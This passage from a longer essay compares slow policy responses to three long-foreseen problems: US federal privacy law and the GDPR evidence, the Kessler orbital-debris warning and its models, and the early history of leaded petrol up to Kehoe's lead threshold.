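| State laws in force | Value of no federal law to business groups | Value of no federal law to privacy groups | Result |
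|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 5 | 1 | Business groups block the compromise |
| Some, mostly mild | 3 | 3 | Both accept it |
| Many, some strict | 2 | 5 | Privacy groups block it |

The period when both sides would accept a federal law may be short. The 2022 committee vote fits the middle row of the table, and the two Californians who voted against the bill came from a state already in the bottom row. Goodloe made a similar point when she said that earlier negotiators had started from a blank slate. The example does not explain 2024, when the decisive opposition came from Republican leaders even though businesses had more state laws to worry about than before.

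### Whether individuals should be able to sue

Privacy groups and most Democrats want individuals to be able to sue companies for violations themselves, known as a private right of action. Fitzgerald told the hearing that the FTC and state attorneys general will not take up individual cases, so a person would have no remedy if a company ignored their deletion request. The 2026 bill would also require regulators to give a company written notice and at least 45 days to correct a violation before suing, according to Hunton's *House Republicans Introduce Comprehensive Federal Privacy Bill* (2026).

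Business groups and most Republicans fear lawsuits brought mainly to extract settlements. California's wiretapping law, for example, allows damages of $5,000 per violation without proof of harm, and lawyers have applied it to tracking software on ordinary websites. A small shop whose site tracked 10,000 Californians could in theory owe $50 million, so it has reason to settle even a weak claim. National Law Review's *California Closes 2026 Legislative Session With Sweeping New Privacy and AI Laws* (2026) cites a Reuters count of more than 4,700 digital wiretapping suits since 2022. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, signed a law that lets only the state attorney general bring one common type of claim against websites.

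Without fixed damages, however, hardly anyone would sue, because a person who loses $20 through the misuse of an address will not hire a lawyer to recover it. The drafters of the 2022 and 2024 bills sought a compromise, with limits meant to protect small businesses (Null, 2026, *Congress's New Privacy Bill Is Built on Empty Promises*). California's experience suggests that the amount of the damages and what triggers them matter more than whether people have a right to sue.

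### Europe from 1970 to the GDPR

The West German state of Hesse passed the world's first data protection law in 1970. Like the American Privacy Act, it covered only government records. Sweden followed with a national law in 1973, and West Germany and France had passed theirs by 1978. All three national laws also covered companies, a step the American commission advised against.

National data protection laws then differed across Europe's common market, and some countries had none. In 1989 the French regulator would not let Fiat's French branch send staff records to Italy, which had no data protection law, until Fiat promised by contract to protect them. Companies and governments needed common rules for data to cross borders freely, so the European Union adopted a directive in 1995. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced it in May 2018. Under the GDPR, a company must have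 a legal basis, such as consent or a contract, for everything it does with personal data. Regulators can fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can claim compensation.

The 1995 directive also restricted the transfer of Europeans' data to countries with weaker protection, which might have pushed Congress to act. But in 2000 the United States and the EU agreed on Safe Harbor, which let American companies receive the data if they promised to follow a set of principles. A European court struck it down in 2015 and its successor in 2020, and a third arrangement has operated since 2023. These agreements reduced the pressure on Congress, much as the Judgment Fund did over nuclear waste, because companies could keep trading without a new law.

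### The case for American inaction

Separate federal laws protect credit reports, school records, video rentals, medical records, financial data and information collected online from children under 13. The FTC sues companies that break their own privacy promises, and Facebook paid a record $5 billion in 2019 to settle such a case. Defenders of this approach argue that it deals with proven harms and leaves companies free to experiment elsewhere.

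Opponents of a comprehensive law can cite economic research on the GDPR. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. After the GDPR took effect, about a third of the available apps left the store and the number of new apps entering it fell by half. Using a model of how people choose apps, the paper estimated that the regulation would reduce both app use and the benefit to users by about a third in the long run.

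Other researchers used American firms as a comparison group. Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, found that European technology ventures had about 18% fewer weekly investment deals, relative to American ones, after GDPR took effect. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, studied seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. European firms cut the data they stored by 26% and their processing by 15% relative to similar American firms, as if the price of data had risen by a fifth.

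The GDPR may also have helped the largest companies at first. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, tracked more than 27,000 popular websites and the outside firms, such as advertising networks, whose code they load. Soon after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, the sites were using about 15% fewer of these firms, and the market for the firms' services had become about 17% more concentrated, with Google gaining share. Both effects had faded by the end of the year.

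### Replies to that case

Most of these studies measure what firms lost, though the law was meant to cause some of that loss. A 26% fall in stored data hurts a company that wanted the data but benefits people who did not want the company to have it, and none of the studies estimates the value of that benefit. *The Effect of Privacy Regulation on the Data Industry* (Aridor, Che and Salz, 2023) found that the number of visitors a tracking firm could observe fell by about 12.5% when European travel sites had to offer a real choice about tracking, so at least some people will act on a preference for privacy when it is easy to do so.

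The app study is the most striking and the hardest to interpret. Developers everywhere sell through the same store, so the study relies mainly on comparing the periods before and after the GDPR. Google was tightening its store rules in those years, which may explain some of the departures. Investment in Europe may have fallen partly because investors were uncertain about the new law, an effect that should shrink as courts clarify it.

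Sector laws leave gaps. The federal medical privacy rules cover doctors and insurers but not most health apps or fitness trackers. In July 2026 a Senate committee voted 22 to 0 to advance a bill that would extend protection to such data, according to Mondaq's *HIPRA Advances Out Of Senate HELP Committee* (2026). The bill came 30 years after the original medical privacy law, which shows how slowly Congress fills these gaps. The FTC is also a weak deterrent. It generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive act, and the $5 billion penalty Facebook agreed to in 2019 was about 7% of its revenue that year.

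The studies justify caution about copying the GDPR, but they are less useful for explaining Congress's long delay, which began decades before anyone could measure the regulation's effects. Hardly anyone in the current debate defends having no federal law. The Chamber of Commerce and EPIC both want one, but each prefers the present situation to the other's version.

### What the early warnings missed

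Critics in the 1960s correctly warned that computers would make it easy to combine records, but most of them expected the threat to come from a single government computer. Much of the later harm came instead from thousands of companies that collected data for advertising and sold it.

Blackburn (2026), a Republican senator from Tennessee, gathers some of the official evidence in *Big Tech Is Jeopardizing Your Data Privacy*. One data broker told the FTC in 2014 that it held more than 700 billion pieces of data. Ten years later, none of the nine social media and streaming companies the FTC studied could give it a complete list of the outsiders they shared users' information with. Researchers at Duke University found in 2023 that they could buy the addresses and health conditions of American service members for as little as 12 cents a record. Blackburn writes as an advocate, and the figures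 show the scale of the trade better than the damage, which few people can trace to a particular sale.

The early warnings were good enough to guide a general privacy law, even though no one in 1966 could have described an advertising industry on a network that did not yet exist. Baran had described the network's structure, Miller had written about commercial files, and the 1973 committee had asked for rules that would have applied to companies of any kind. A specific warning about web tracking came by 2000 at the latest, when the FTC asked for legislation. Congress then had about fourteen years to act before the broker disclosures of 2014, by which time many organizations already held copies of people's data.

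The original fear has also come back. Under the second Trump administration, staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, gained access to records at the Social Security Administration, the tax service, the Department of Homeland Security and other agencies, and shared them. According to *Representative April McClain Delaney Introduces Bill to Strengthen Privacy Protections* (2026), published by her office, they escaped accountability through loopholes in the Privacy Act. Her bill of 3 December would let courts order agencies to stop such sharing. This account comes from a Democratic opponent of the administration, but the episode supports Baran's view that stopping one data centre would not stop the government from joining its files.

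### How far a better forecast would have helped

A better forecast might have changed Congress's decision in 1974 to take companies out of the bill and ask a commission to study them, which is what legislators do when they doubt that a problem is serious. Ervin's original bill would have had a stronger case if they had known that companies would one day record most of what people read, bought and searched for. The industry that later fought such laws hardly existed. Banks, insurers and credit bureaus would still have objected, so a different decision is plausible but not certain.

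A better forecast would have done little after 2000. Officials had already described the problem, and the evidence improved with each FTC report, but the parties kept disagreeing about the same two questions. The next step of the counterfactual test is to suppose that the decision-makers bore the whole loss. If a broker sells a record for 12 cents, and the sale adds one chance in a thousand that a fraudster takes $1,000 from the person it describes, the expected loss is $1, about eight times the price. The broker sells anyway because it does not pay that dollar. If brokers had to pay it, they would stop most such sales themselves and have much less reason to resist a law. Instead, the loss is spread over millions of people who barely notice it, while the companies that gain have a strong reason to lobby.

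State and European privacy laws show that Congress had the means to act. The lack of a federal law since 2000 has therefore been mainly a failure of incentives, though there was also honest disagreement about cost. Between 1974 and 2000, the failure of foresight was larger than it was for nuclear waste, because legislators could not calculate how data collection would grow as they could for spent fuel. A new law could restrict what companies collect from 2027 onwards, but Congress has no practical way to retrieve records that brokers sold and resold during the delay.

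## Orbital debris: the Kessler warning of 1978 and the slow response

Orbital debris consists of human-made objects in Earth orbit that no longer serve a purpose, such as dead satellites, spent rocket stages and their fragments. In 1978 two NASA scientists, Donald Kessler and Burton Cour-Palais, warned that collisions among these objects could one day produce fragments faster than the atmosphere removed them. As with personal data, there is no practical way to recover debris once it has spread. But orbits follow well-understood physical laws, so the debris problem was much easier to forecast than the trade in data.

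### Speed, altitude and decay

Most tracked debris is in low Earth orbit, between about 160 and 2,000 kilometres up. A satellite at 550 kilometres travels at about 7.6 kilometres a second. Orbits cross at many angles, so two objects can collide at up to twice that speed. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, averaged over randomly oriented orbits and found a typical collision speed of four thirds of the orbital speed, or about 10 kilometres a second. At that speed a ten-gram fragment has as much kinetic energy as a one-tonne car at about 115 kilometres an hour.

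Thin air slows objects in low orbit until they fall and mostly burn up. Debris below 600 kilometres usually comes down within several years. At 800 kilometres it can stay up for centuries, and above 1,000 kilometres for a thousand years or more. An active sun heats and expands the upper atmosphere, so objects fall sooner.

In its *Annual Space Environment Report* (2026), the European Space Agency (ESA) counted about 45,000 tracked objects in orbit at the end of 2025. Ground tracking usually detects only objects at least 10 centimetres across. ESA estimates that another 1.2 million measure between 1 and 10 centimetres, and some of these could destroy a satellite without warning.

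### What Kessler and Cour-Palais predicted

The warning appeared in *Collision frequency of artificial satellites* (1978), which compared the growth of debris with theories about the asteroid belt. The method treats orbiting objects rather like molecules in a gas. Take a layer of space with volume *V* that contains *n* objects per cubic kilometre. If two objects collide whenever their paths cross within an area *S*, and they approach each other at speed *v*, then

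collisions per second = ½ × *n*² × *S* × *v* × *V*.

The factor of one half prevents counting each pair twice. Thiele and colleagues use the same formula for the crowded layer near 550 kilometres, where most of SpaceX's Starlink internet satellites were flying in 2025. The layer held roughly 3,600 satellites in 18 billion cubic kilometres. With a collision area of 300 square metres, each satellite sweeps out about 260 cubic kilometres a day. If none of them steered, two satellites would come close enough for a possible collision about every 11 days.

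Because *n* is squared, doubling the number of objects quadruples the number of collisions, while doubling the number of old rocket stages only doubles the number of explosions. If the number of objects keeps growing, collisions must therefore eventually outnumber explosions.

Kessler and Cour-Palais concluded that under certain conditions a debris belt could begin to form before 2000 and become a significant problem in the following century, but that early limits on launches and changes in operating procedures could delay it significantly. According to Kessler's later account, *The Kessler Syndrome* (Kessler, 2009), he and Cour-Palais estimated in 1978 that the 3,866 objects then in the catalogue would produce 0.013 catastrophic collisions a year, or one in about 77 years. Because the catalogue was growing, they expected the first around 2000. Kessler thought the only way to prevent exponential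 growth was to leave fewer dead satellites and rocket stages in orbit.

John Gabbard, who worked at the North American air defence command, coined the name "Kessler syndrome" for this cascade of collisions. Kessler never meant that it would take only days or months, though films and news stories often show it happening within hours.

### Collisions since 1978

In July 1996 a fragment of an Ariane rocket stage that had exploded ten years earlier cut the stabilising boom off Cerise, a small French military satellite. Engineers regained control of Cerise and kept using it. Kessler counts three accidental collisions between catalogued objects from 1991 to 2008, none of them catastrophic.

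The first catastrophic collision came on 10 February 2009, when Iridium 33, a working American communications satellite, hit Cosmos 2251, a dead Russian one, about 790 kilometres up. The collision created more than 2,300 catalogued fragments. Kessler and Cour-Palais had expected two catastrophic collisions by then if the number of objects in orbit grew at the lower of the rates in their 1978 paper, which was close to the actual rate.

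This forecast was very good, partly because it contained errors in opposite directions. The true collision area was about 2.5 times larger than the paper assumed, which made collisions more likely. But the paper also ignored antennas and solar panels, and an impact on one of those is less likely to break up the whole satellite. It also missed several sources of small debris, including paint flecks and coolant leaking from nuclear reactors.

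The largest single addition to orbital debris came in January 2007, when the Chinese armed forces deliberately destroyed an old weather satellite, Fengyun-1C, in a missile test about 850 kilometres up. Gopalan and Honnappa (2026) report in *Averting 'Gravity'* that about 2,100 of its more than 3,500 fragments are still in orbit, compared with about 700 from the 2009 collision. In November 2024 the International Space Station had to dodge a piece of Fengyun-1C.

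One part of the 1978 prediction has not come true. Kessler expected collisions to become an important source of debris by about 2000, but explosions and other break-ups still produce more debris than collisions do. ESA attributes 43% of break-ups over the past ten years to propulsion failures and about 1% to collisions with known objects.

### An illustrative model of runaway growth

A simple equation shows how a population of debris can be stable at one size and run away at another. Let *N* be the number of objects in orbit, *A* the number that operators add each year, *τ* the average number of years an object stays up, and *k* a constant that combines the chance of a collision with the number of fragments it produces. Then

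yearly change in *N* = *A* + *kN*² − *N*/*τ*.

Suppose *A* is 75, *τ* is 50 years and *k* is 0.000001. These numbers are illustrative, but *k* is a plausible size, because the 1978 collision rate gives almost exactly this value if each collision makes about 1,150 trackable fragments. With 5,000 objects in orbit, operators add 75 a year, collisions add 25 and the atmosphere removes 100, so the population is steady. It is also steady at 15,000, when collisions add 225 and the atmosphere removes 300. A population slightly above 5,000 falls back, but one slightly above 15,000 keeps growing.

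The two balance points exist only if *A* is below 1/(4*kτ*²), which is 100 here. Above that threshold, debris grows without limit from any starting point. Halving *τ*, the time objects stay in orbit, raises the threshold to 400 because *τ* is squared.

| Objects added a year | Years in orbit | Stable level | Runaway growth above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 50 | 5,000 | 15,000 |
| 120 | 50 | None | Any level |
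| 75 | 25 | About 2,000 | About 38,000 |
| 0 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |

The last row means that if there were already more than 20,000 objects, stopping all launches would come too late.

Runaway growth can also start very slowly. If a weapons test raised the population from 5,000 to 16,000 objects, the total would at first rise by only 11 a year and would look almost stable for several generations. It would take about 190 years to double, and then fewer than 50 more to grow beyond any limit.

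Real orbits are more complicated, because objects at 400 kilometres and 1,400 kilometres have very different lifetimes and working satellites can often avoid collisions. Researchers therefore use models with many altitude layers and several kinds of object. *The Capacity of Low Earth Orbit Computed using Source-sink Modeling* (D'Ambrosio, Lifson and Linares, 2022) uses one such model to estimate how many satellites low orbit can hold, and it too defines capacity by the stable balance points.

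### From NASA's first research to the five-year rule

The first response was quick. Around the time of the warning, researchers found that explosions of 19 American upper stages had produced 42% of the catalogued objects, and that military trackers were missing many others. NASA began funding Kessler's research in October 1979. Leftover propellant had caused many of the explosions, and burning it off was cheap. The operators of the American Delta rocket started doing so in 1981, and Europe's Ariane programme made a similar change in 1990. The catalogue grew by about 300 objects a year instead of the 510 Kessler had projected, which he attributes partly to these measures. High solar activity and the decline in Soviet launches also helped.

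Getting dead satellites out of orbit took much longer. NASA, ESA and the Japanese and Russian agencies founded the Inter-Agency Space Debris Coordination Committee in 1993, and agencies including China's later joined. NASA adopted a guideline in 1995 that spacecraft should leave low orbit within 25 years of finishing their work. The committee published a similar guideline in 2002, 24 years after Kessler's 1978 warning. The committee's guideline is voluntary unless a government writes it into national law or licences.

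ESA measures compliance among satellites and rocket stages that would have stayed in orbit too long if their operators had done nothing. The ranges below give the share that operators cleared in time over roughly the past decade.

| | Cleared within the 25-year limit | Cleared within a 5-year limit |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites in low orbit | 5% to 85% | 5% to 65% |
| Rocket stages in low orbit | 45% to 90% | 30% to 80% |

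Compliance is rising, largely because of the big new constellations, which are groups of satellites that work together. Almost 90% of these satellites fly low enough to fall within 25 years on their own. Only 57% of satellites heavier than a tonne that have ended their missions since 2020 are due to come down in time. ESA considers current compliance too low for a sustainable orbital environment and says the usual 90% target will have to rise to nearly 100%.

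The United States tightened its rules in September 2022, when the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses commercial satellites' use of radio, cut the time a satellite may stay in low orbit after its mission from 25 years to five. The rule covers satellites launched from late September 2024, including foreign ones that serve the American market. ESA adopted a five-year limit for its own missions in 2023. That October, the FCC issued its first debris fine, charging Dish Network $150,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a communications satellite, for leaving a satellite too close to the much higher geostationary orbit.

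### Removing what is already there

Disposal rules do not address objects that are already dead, which account for about 95% of ESA's index of long-term risk in low orbit. Spent rocket stages alone account for 65%. The Zenit-2 rocket first flew in 1985, seven years after the warning. Its upper stages, which weigh about nine tonnes each, filled the top places in a 2020 ranking of dangerous derelicts by an international group of specialists.

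Gopalan and Honnappa report that no mission has yet brought down a piece of debris. In 2022 a Chinese spacecraft towed a dead navigation satellite from geostationary orbit to a higher one. The Japanese company Astroscale inspected an old rocket stage at close range in 2024 and plans to launch a mission in Japan's 2027 fiscal year to capture it. ESA plans a 2028 launch for ClearSpace-1, which will try to remove one derelict. Such missions cost about $100 million each, and none can collect small fragments.

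NASA modelling around 2010 suggested that removing about five large objects a year, together with 90% compliance with the 25-year rule, could roughly stabilise low orbit. At today's prices, the removals would cost $500 million a year, less than 0.1% of the $686 billion space economy. The modelling predates the large constellations, so its estimate is probably too optimistic now. The country that launched an object also keeps jurisdiction over it after it stops working, so nobody else may legally remove it without permission, and many of the worst derelicts are Russian.

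### Why operators spend too little

An operator that leaves a dead satellite in orbit bears only part of the risk it creates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that disposing of a satellite costs $3 million in fuel and lost service, and that leaving it in orbit creates a 1% chance of a collision that would cost all operators together $2 billion. The expected loss is $20 million, so disposal is worthwhile for the operators as a group. But an operator with 5% of the exposed satellites expects to lose only $1 million, so it leaves the satellite in orbit. Only an operator with more than 15% would pay for disposal out of self-interest. This is the same collective action problem that kept countries from acting in the cost-loss example.

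Delay weakens the incentive further. If the loss would come in a century and the operator discounts the future at 5% a year, its $1 million share is equivalent to a loss of only about $7,600 today.

The law does little to correct this. Under the 1972 Liability Convention, a country pays for damage in orbit only if it or its operators were at fault, and the owner of a satellite disabled by a small fragment usually cannot tell whose fragment it was.

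SpaceX is a partial exception because it has so much to lose. Its Starlink network has more than 11,000 satellites, well over half of all those working in low orbit. SpaceX is moving many of them to lower altitudes, where there is less debris, and shares its collision warnings with other operators for free. It has much less at risk at 800 to 1,000 kilometres, where debris lasts longest, so self-interest gives it less reason to pay for cleanup there.

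### Charging for the use of orbits

Economists have proposed charging operators for the risk they impose on others. In 2020 Akhil Rao, Matthew Burgess and Daniel Kaffine estimated the effect of an international orbital-use fee, a yearly charge on every satellite in orbit. The best fee in their model rose by about 14% a year, to about $235,000 per satellite in 2040. By then it would raise the long-run value of the satellite industry from about $600 billion to about $3 trillion, because fewer satellites would be lost to collisions and operators would stop crowding the best orbits.

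At the 2040 rate, Starlink would owe about $2.6 billion a year for its current fleet. Its 2025 revenue was $11.4 billion, so the charge would be large enough to affect how many satellites it launched.

A refundable deposit would target disposal more directly. In the example above, the operator saves $2 million by leaving its satellite in orbit, so any larger deposit would persuade it to bring the satellite down. A flat yearly fee is less precise because it charges the same for a satellite at 400 kilometres as for one at 1,200, which does far more lasting harm.

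The gains estimated in the 2020 study depend on a model of an industry that has changed greatly since. Getting countries to act together is a harder problem. If only one country charged a high fee, operators could license their satellites in another. No major launching country charges such a fee.

### Low orbit in 2026

Operators put about 4,400 new satellites into orbit in 2025, another record. Collision avoidance is now routine. Starlink satellites made 148,696 avoidance manoeuvres between June and November 2025, or one every 1.8 minutes across the fleet.

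Thiele and colleagues examine what would happen if satellites stopped steering to avoid collisions, for example because of a severe solar storm or a software failure. Their CRASH Clock is the average time until two objects would come close enough for a possible collision. It was 164 days at the start of 2018, 5.5 days in June 2025 and 2.5 days in May 2026. The latest value implies a 33% chance of such an encounter within the first day.

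These figures depend strongly on how close two satellites must pass to count as a possible collision. The threshold is 10 metres, and lowering it to 4.8 metres raises the 2025 value to 23 days. With either threshold, however, the clock fell about thirtyfold between 2018 and 2025. The clock measures dependence on error-free operation, so a short clock is not evidence of a runaway cascade.

Lewis (2026), in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations*, counts more than 1.8 million satellites in planned constellations, including the million orbiting data centres of SpaceX's Starmind. He calculated how many satellites each of sixteen constellations could maintain before its own break-ups caused trouble, ignoring all existing debris. Nine may be too large. Six of these could cause runaway growth in fragments, and the other three could raise their number to a higher but stable level.

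The number of satellites in a network is a poor guide to the danger. A planned Starlink network of 15,000 passes both of Lewis's tests, but Eutelsat Next, with 528, fails the milder one. At 1,800 kilometres, where Blue Origin plans to put part of Project Sunrise, the runaway limit is less than one satellite. Some results depend on guesses about the size and working life of the satellites, and companies often apply to launch more satellites than they do. But Starmind, the largest plan, exceeds the runaway limit whether Lewis assumes an existing Starlink satellite or the much bigger one that SpaceX has described.

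Regulators usually assess the risk from each satellite separately, and treat its chance of hitting a large object as zero while it can steer. This hides the effect of scale. If operators replaced a million satellites every five years and failed to dispose of 1% of them, they would leave 2,000 dead satellites a year.

### Has runaway growth begun?

Several studies have concluded that parts of low orbit passed the threshold long ago. Kessler and Anz-Meador, in *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit* (2001), found that the regions near 900 and 1,400 kilometres held too many intact objects in February 1999. In 2025 Lewis and Kessler repeated the analysis under the same title and found that the problem region had spread to all altitudes between 520 and 1,000 kilometres.

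Lewis now thinks the 2025 result was probably too pessimistic. Both studies assumed that no object can steer, although Starlink satellites, which made up much of the newer catalogue, can. That assumption matters less at 900 kilometres and above, where the objects are mainly old rocket stages and fragments that cannot steer. In ESA's simulations, collisions among existing objects would increase the debris in low orbit even if nobody launched anything again, which supports the bleaker view of those regions. ESA expects that if current behaviour continues for 200 years, the risk will reach four times its first sustainability target.

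In Gopalan and Honnappa's model of runaway debris, each satellite can handle only so many close approaches at once, so avoidance fails more often as fragments multiply. Above a certain launch rate, debris jumps from a low level to a high one and settles there instead of growing for ever. To return to the low level, operators have to cut launches well below the rate that caused the jump. Better avoidance lets them launch more before the jump, but they then need deeper cuts to recover. If the basic failure rate of manoeuvres is 10%, launches have to fall to 15% below the tipping point, and if it is 0.5%, to 39% below.

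In this model, the number of fragments also stays low for a while after the launch rate passes the tipping point. The model is highly simplified and covers a single layer of space, so its percentages are not forecasts for real orbits. The lag is still a reason to distrust the argument that low orbit must be safe because no collision since 2009 has been as bad as the one that year.

Specialists therefore disagree mostly about how far the unstable region extends and where growth would end. Hardly any expect a sudden collapse. A cascade would take decades to centuries, and satellites could keep working through its early stages at higher cost and risk.

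### Foresight and incentives in orbit

The 1978 warning gave a lead time of 31 years if the harm began with the 2009 collision. The lead time was about 21 years if parts of low orbit were already unstable in February 1999. In that case, the agencies' shared 25-year guideline came three years too late for those regions.

A better forecast would have changed little before 2009, because Kessler and Cour-Palais had already identified the mechanism, the approximate date and the remedy. The cheap part of the remedy was adopted within a few years. No one in 1978 foresaw private companies launching thousands of satellites a year, but the warning did not depend on who launched them. Kessler repeated the warning in 2009 and listed large constellations among the most dangerous activities, a decade before the first big batch of Starlink satellites.

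The weapons tests are the clearest evidence that the slow response was not due to ignorance of the danger. China's space agency belonged to the committee whose 2002 guidelines advised against deliberately destroying satellites in long-lived orbits. The armed forces that ran China's 2007 test may not have consulted the agency, but the danger was public knowledge. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites in November 2021, when the effects of the Chinese test were well known. The Russian satellite was lower, at under 500 kilometres, so most of its fragments fell much sooner. Both governments evidently considered demonstrating the weapon more important than avoiding debris.

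The slow response was mainly a failure of incentives. A single owner of every satellite since 1978, bearing every loss, would have had good reason to insist on prompt disposal. Bringing down a rocket stage with its remaining fuel was feasible long before 2002, and the Zenit-2 stages would have been an obvious place to start. A lack of means explains more of the delay in removing old objects, because nobody had the technology to catch a tumbling nine-tonne stage and the law still requires its owner's consent. But an owner facing the whole loss would probably have paid to develop that technology before the 2020s.

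One can reasonably argue that the slow response did little harm. One catastrophic accident in almost fifty years is a small loss compared with the value of the services that satellites provide, and strict rules in the 1980s would have made a young industry more expensive. This argument was stronger when a few hundred satellites were launched each year than it is now, when regulators are considering applications for more than a million.

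## Leaded petrol: a warning in 1925 and a worldwide end in 2021

From 1923 refiners sold petrol containing tetraethyl lead, and engines released the lead in their exhaust. Scientists warned within a few years that this could slowly poison the public. For about forty years, the makers of leaded petrol controlled most of the evidence about the harm it did. Satellite operators never had that control over evidence about orbital debris, because anyone with a good radar can count it. The United States began to limit leaded petrol in the 1970s, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021.

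### Why refiners chose lead

A petrol engine squeezes fuel and air before a spark ignites them. Squeezing harder gets more work out of the same fuel, but ordinary petrol in the 1920s burned too abruptly under the higher pressure. Drivers heard this as a "knock", which could damage the engine. Charles Kettering, who ran research at General Motors, and his assistant Thomas Midgley spent years looking for an additive that would stop it. Kettering described the search at a government conference in May 1925 (U.S. Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference*, 1925).

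| Additive | Share of the fuel needed | Drawback Kettering gave |
|---|---|---|
| Benzol, a coal product | 40% | Left carbon in the cylinder |
| Iodine | 3% | Too scarce; also left carbon |
| Aniline, a dye ingredient | 2% | Too scarce |
| Tetraethyl lead | About 0.08% | Fouled spark plugs, until he added a bromine compound |

Kettering also said that alcohols prevented knock. The industry's claim that it had no alternative to lead was therefore false, as *Ethyl lead gas history* points out. But lead had commercial advantages. Three cubic centimetres treated a gallon very cheaply, whereas benzol or alcohol would have displaced much of the petrol an oil company wanted to sell. General Motors also held a patent on using lead this way, while anyone could distil alcohol. General Motors and Standard Oil of New Jersey formed the Ethyl Gasoline Corporation to sell the additive. The chemical company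 DuPont, which owned a third of General Motors, made most of the supply, according to Kovarik's *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*.

### The deaths of 1924 and the first study

The first official warning about leaded petrol came in October 1922, four months before the first sale. The chemist William Mansfield Clark wrote to the Public Health Service that the fuel was a serious menace, because lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. *A 'gift of God'?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) traces the response through government archives. A senior official in the Service advised against a study, which might take a year, and preferred to rely on data from the industry. When the Surgeon General asked DuPont about the danger, Midgley replied that nobody had done any experiments but that the average street would probably be free of lead.

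General Motors then paid the federal Bureau of Mines to test exhaust fumes on animals. The first contract left the Bureau fairly free to publish its conclusions. By August 1924 the companies had obtained the right to approve any Bureau paper before publication. Bureau officials even avoided the word "lead" in their letters in case the press saw them.

In late October 1924 five men died at Standard Oil's plant in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and 35 of their 44 co-workers suffered tremors, hallucinations and other severe symptoms. A supervisor suggested the men had gone insane from overwork. Others had already died at plants in Ohio and at DuPont's works in Deepwater, New Jersey, where workers called one building "the House of the Butterflies" because poisoned men snatched at imaginary insects. The day after the fifth death in Elizabeth, the US Bureau of Mines published preliminary findings that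 exhaust from leaded petrol posed little danger to the public. New York City and many other places banned the fuel anyway.

### The conference of May 1925

Ethyl suspended sales on 5 May 1925, and the Surgeon General, Hugh Cumming, held his conference on 20 May. He told the delegates that no federal law allowed him to stop the sale of leaded petrol, even if it proved harmful.

Yandell Henderson, a Yale physiologist, had measured the carbon monoxide in New York's streets and calculated how much lead would accompany it. He estimated that a man in heavy traffic would breathe in half a milligram of lead in ten hours, half the daily dose that one authority thought almost certain to cause poisoning. A month earlier, in a speech quoted in *Dynamic Geochemistry of Tetraethyl Lead Dust during the 20th Century*, he had predicted that the harm would develop so gradually that leaded petrol would be "in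 nearly universal use before the public and the government awakens".

Joseph Aub of Harvard estimated that treating all the petrol Americans burned would spread 50,000 tons of lead a year. The figures support his estimate, since a treated gallon contained about 3.2 grams of lead and Americans were expected to burn 15 billion gallons a year. Alice Hamilton, also of Harvard and a leading authority on industrial poisons, accepted that a factory might control the danger, but asked, "how are you going to control the whole country?" She urged the chemists to find a substitute, as British chemists had done for a toxic aircraft varnish during the First World War.

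Frank Howard, replying for Ethyl, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" that could take a car 50% further on a gallon. If he was right, it would have saved a third of the country's petrol, a large benefit when many people feared oil would run out. He said the company could not abandon it over fears alone, and that only proof of harm should stop it. Nobody had yet traced a case of poisoning to exhaust fumes.

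Both sides wanted more evidence, but they disagreed about what to do in the meantime. Howard wanted sales to continue unless someone proved harm, while Aub, Hamilton and Henderson wanted the product off the market until someone proved it safe. When a poison takes years to act, Howard's rule guarantees that proof of harm comes only after people have absorbed it.

Robert Kehoe, a Cincinnati physician working for the leaded petrol companies, promised that if anyone showed an actual hazard, the companies would stop selling the fuel "from that moment". He did not say what evidence would count or who would judge it. The delegates asked Cumming to appoint seven experts to study the question, using only public money.

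### The committee's 252 men

The Surgeon General's committee (1926) had about seven months for its study. Its doctors examined 252 men, mostly in Dayton and Cincinnati, where some garages still had leaded fuel. The doctors did not know which men had used the fuel. Among other tests, chemists measured the lead in each man's stool as a sign of how much he had taken in.

| Group | Men | Above 0.1 mg of lead per gram of ash | Above 0.3 mg |
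|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers, unleaded petrol | 36 | 35% | 6% |
| Drivers, leaded petrol | 77 | 34% | 2% |
| Garage and petrol workers, unleaded | 21 | 47% | 6% |
| Garage and petrol workers, leaded | 57 | 71% | 15% |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 | 98% | 83% |

The garage workers who handled leaded petrol had absorbed somewhat more lead than the others, but the doctors found no definite poisoning in them or in the drivers. The committee concluded in January 1926 that there were "at present no good grounds" for a ban, provided that regulations controlled the fuel's distribution and use.

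The sample was too small to support much confidence. If leaded petrol made 2.2% of exposed men visibly ill within two years, there would still be a 5% chance (0.978^134) of finding no cases among the 134 exposed men. The study therefore could not rule out a rate that would make 22,000 people ill in a city of a million. It also included no women or children, and two years is a short time for a poison that builds up in bone over decades.

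The committee recognised most of this. It warned that longer exposure might cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character", said the investigation must not lapse, and urged Cumming to ask Congress to pay for it. Nobody followed this advice. Kehoe wrote in 1928 that, since there was no immediate danger, the industry should pay for further studies, supervised by the Public Health Service. Rosner and Markowitz found that Ethyl and scientists it employed did the later work.

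### Kehoe's threshold

Kehoe became Ethyl's medical director and ran a laboratory at the University of Cincinnati that depended heavily on money from the lead and car industries. His view of lead dominated the field until the 1960s. He argued that lead occurs naturally in everyone, that the body excretes about as much as it takes in, and that poisoning begins only above a threshold of about 80 micrograms per 100 millilitres of blood. Ordinary people were well below that, so he saw no danger to them.

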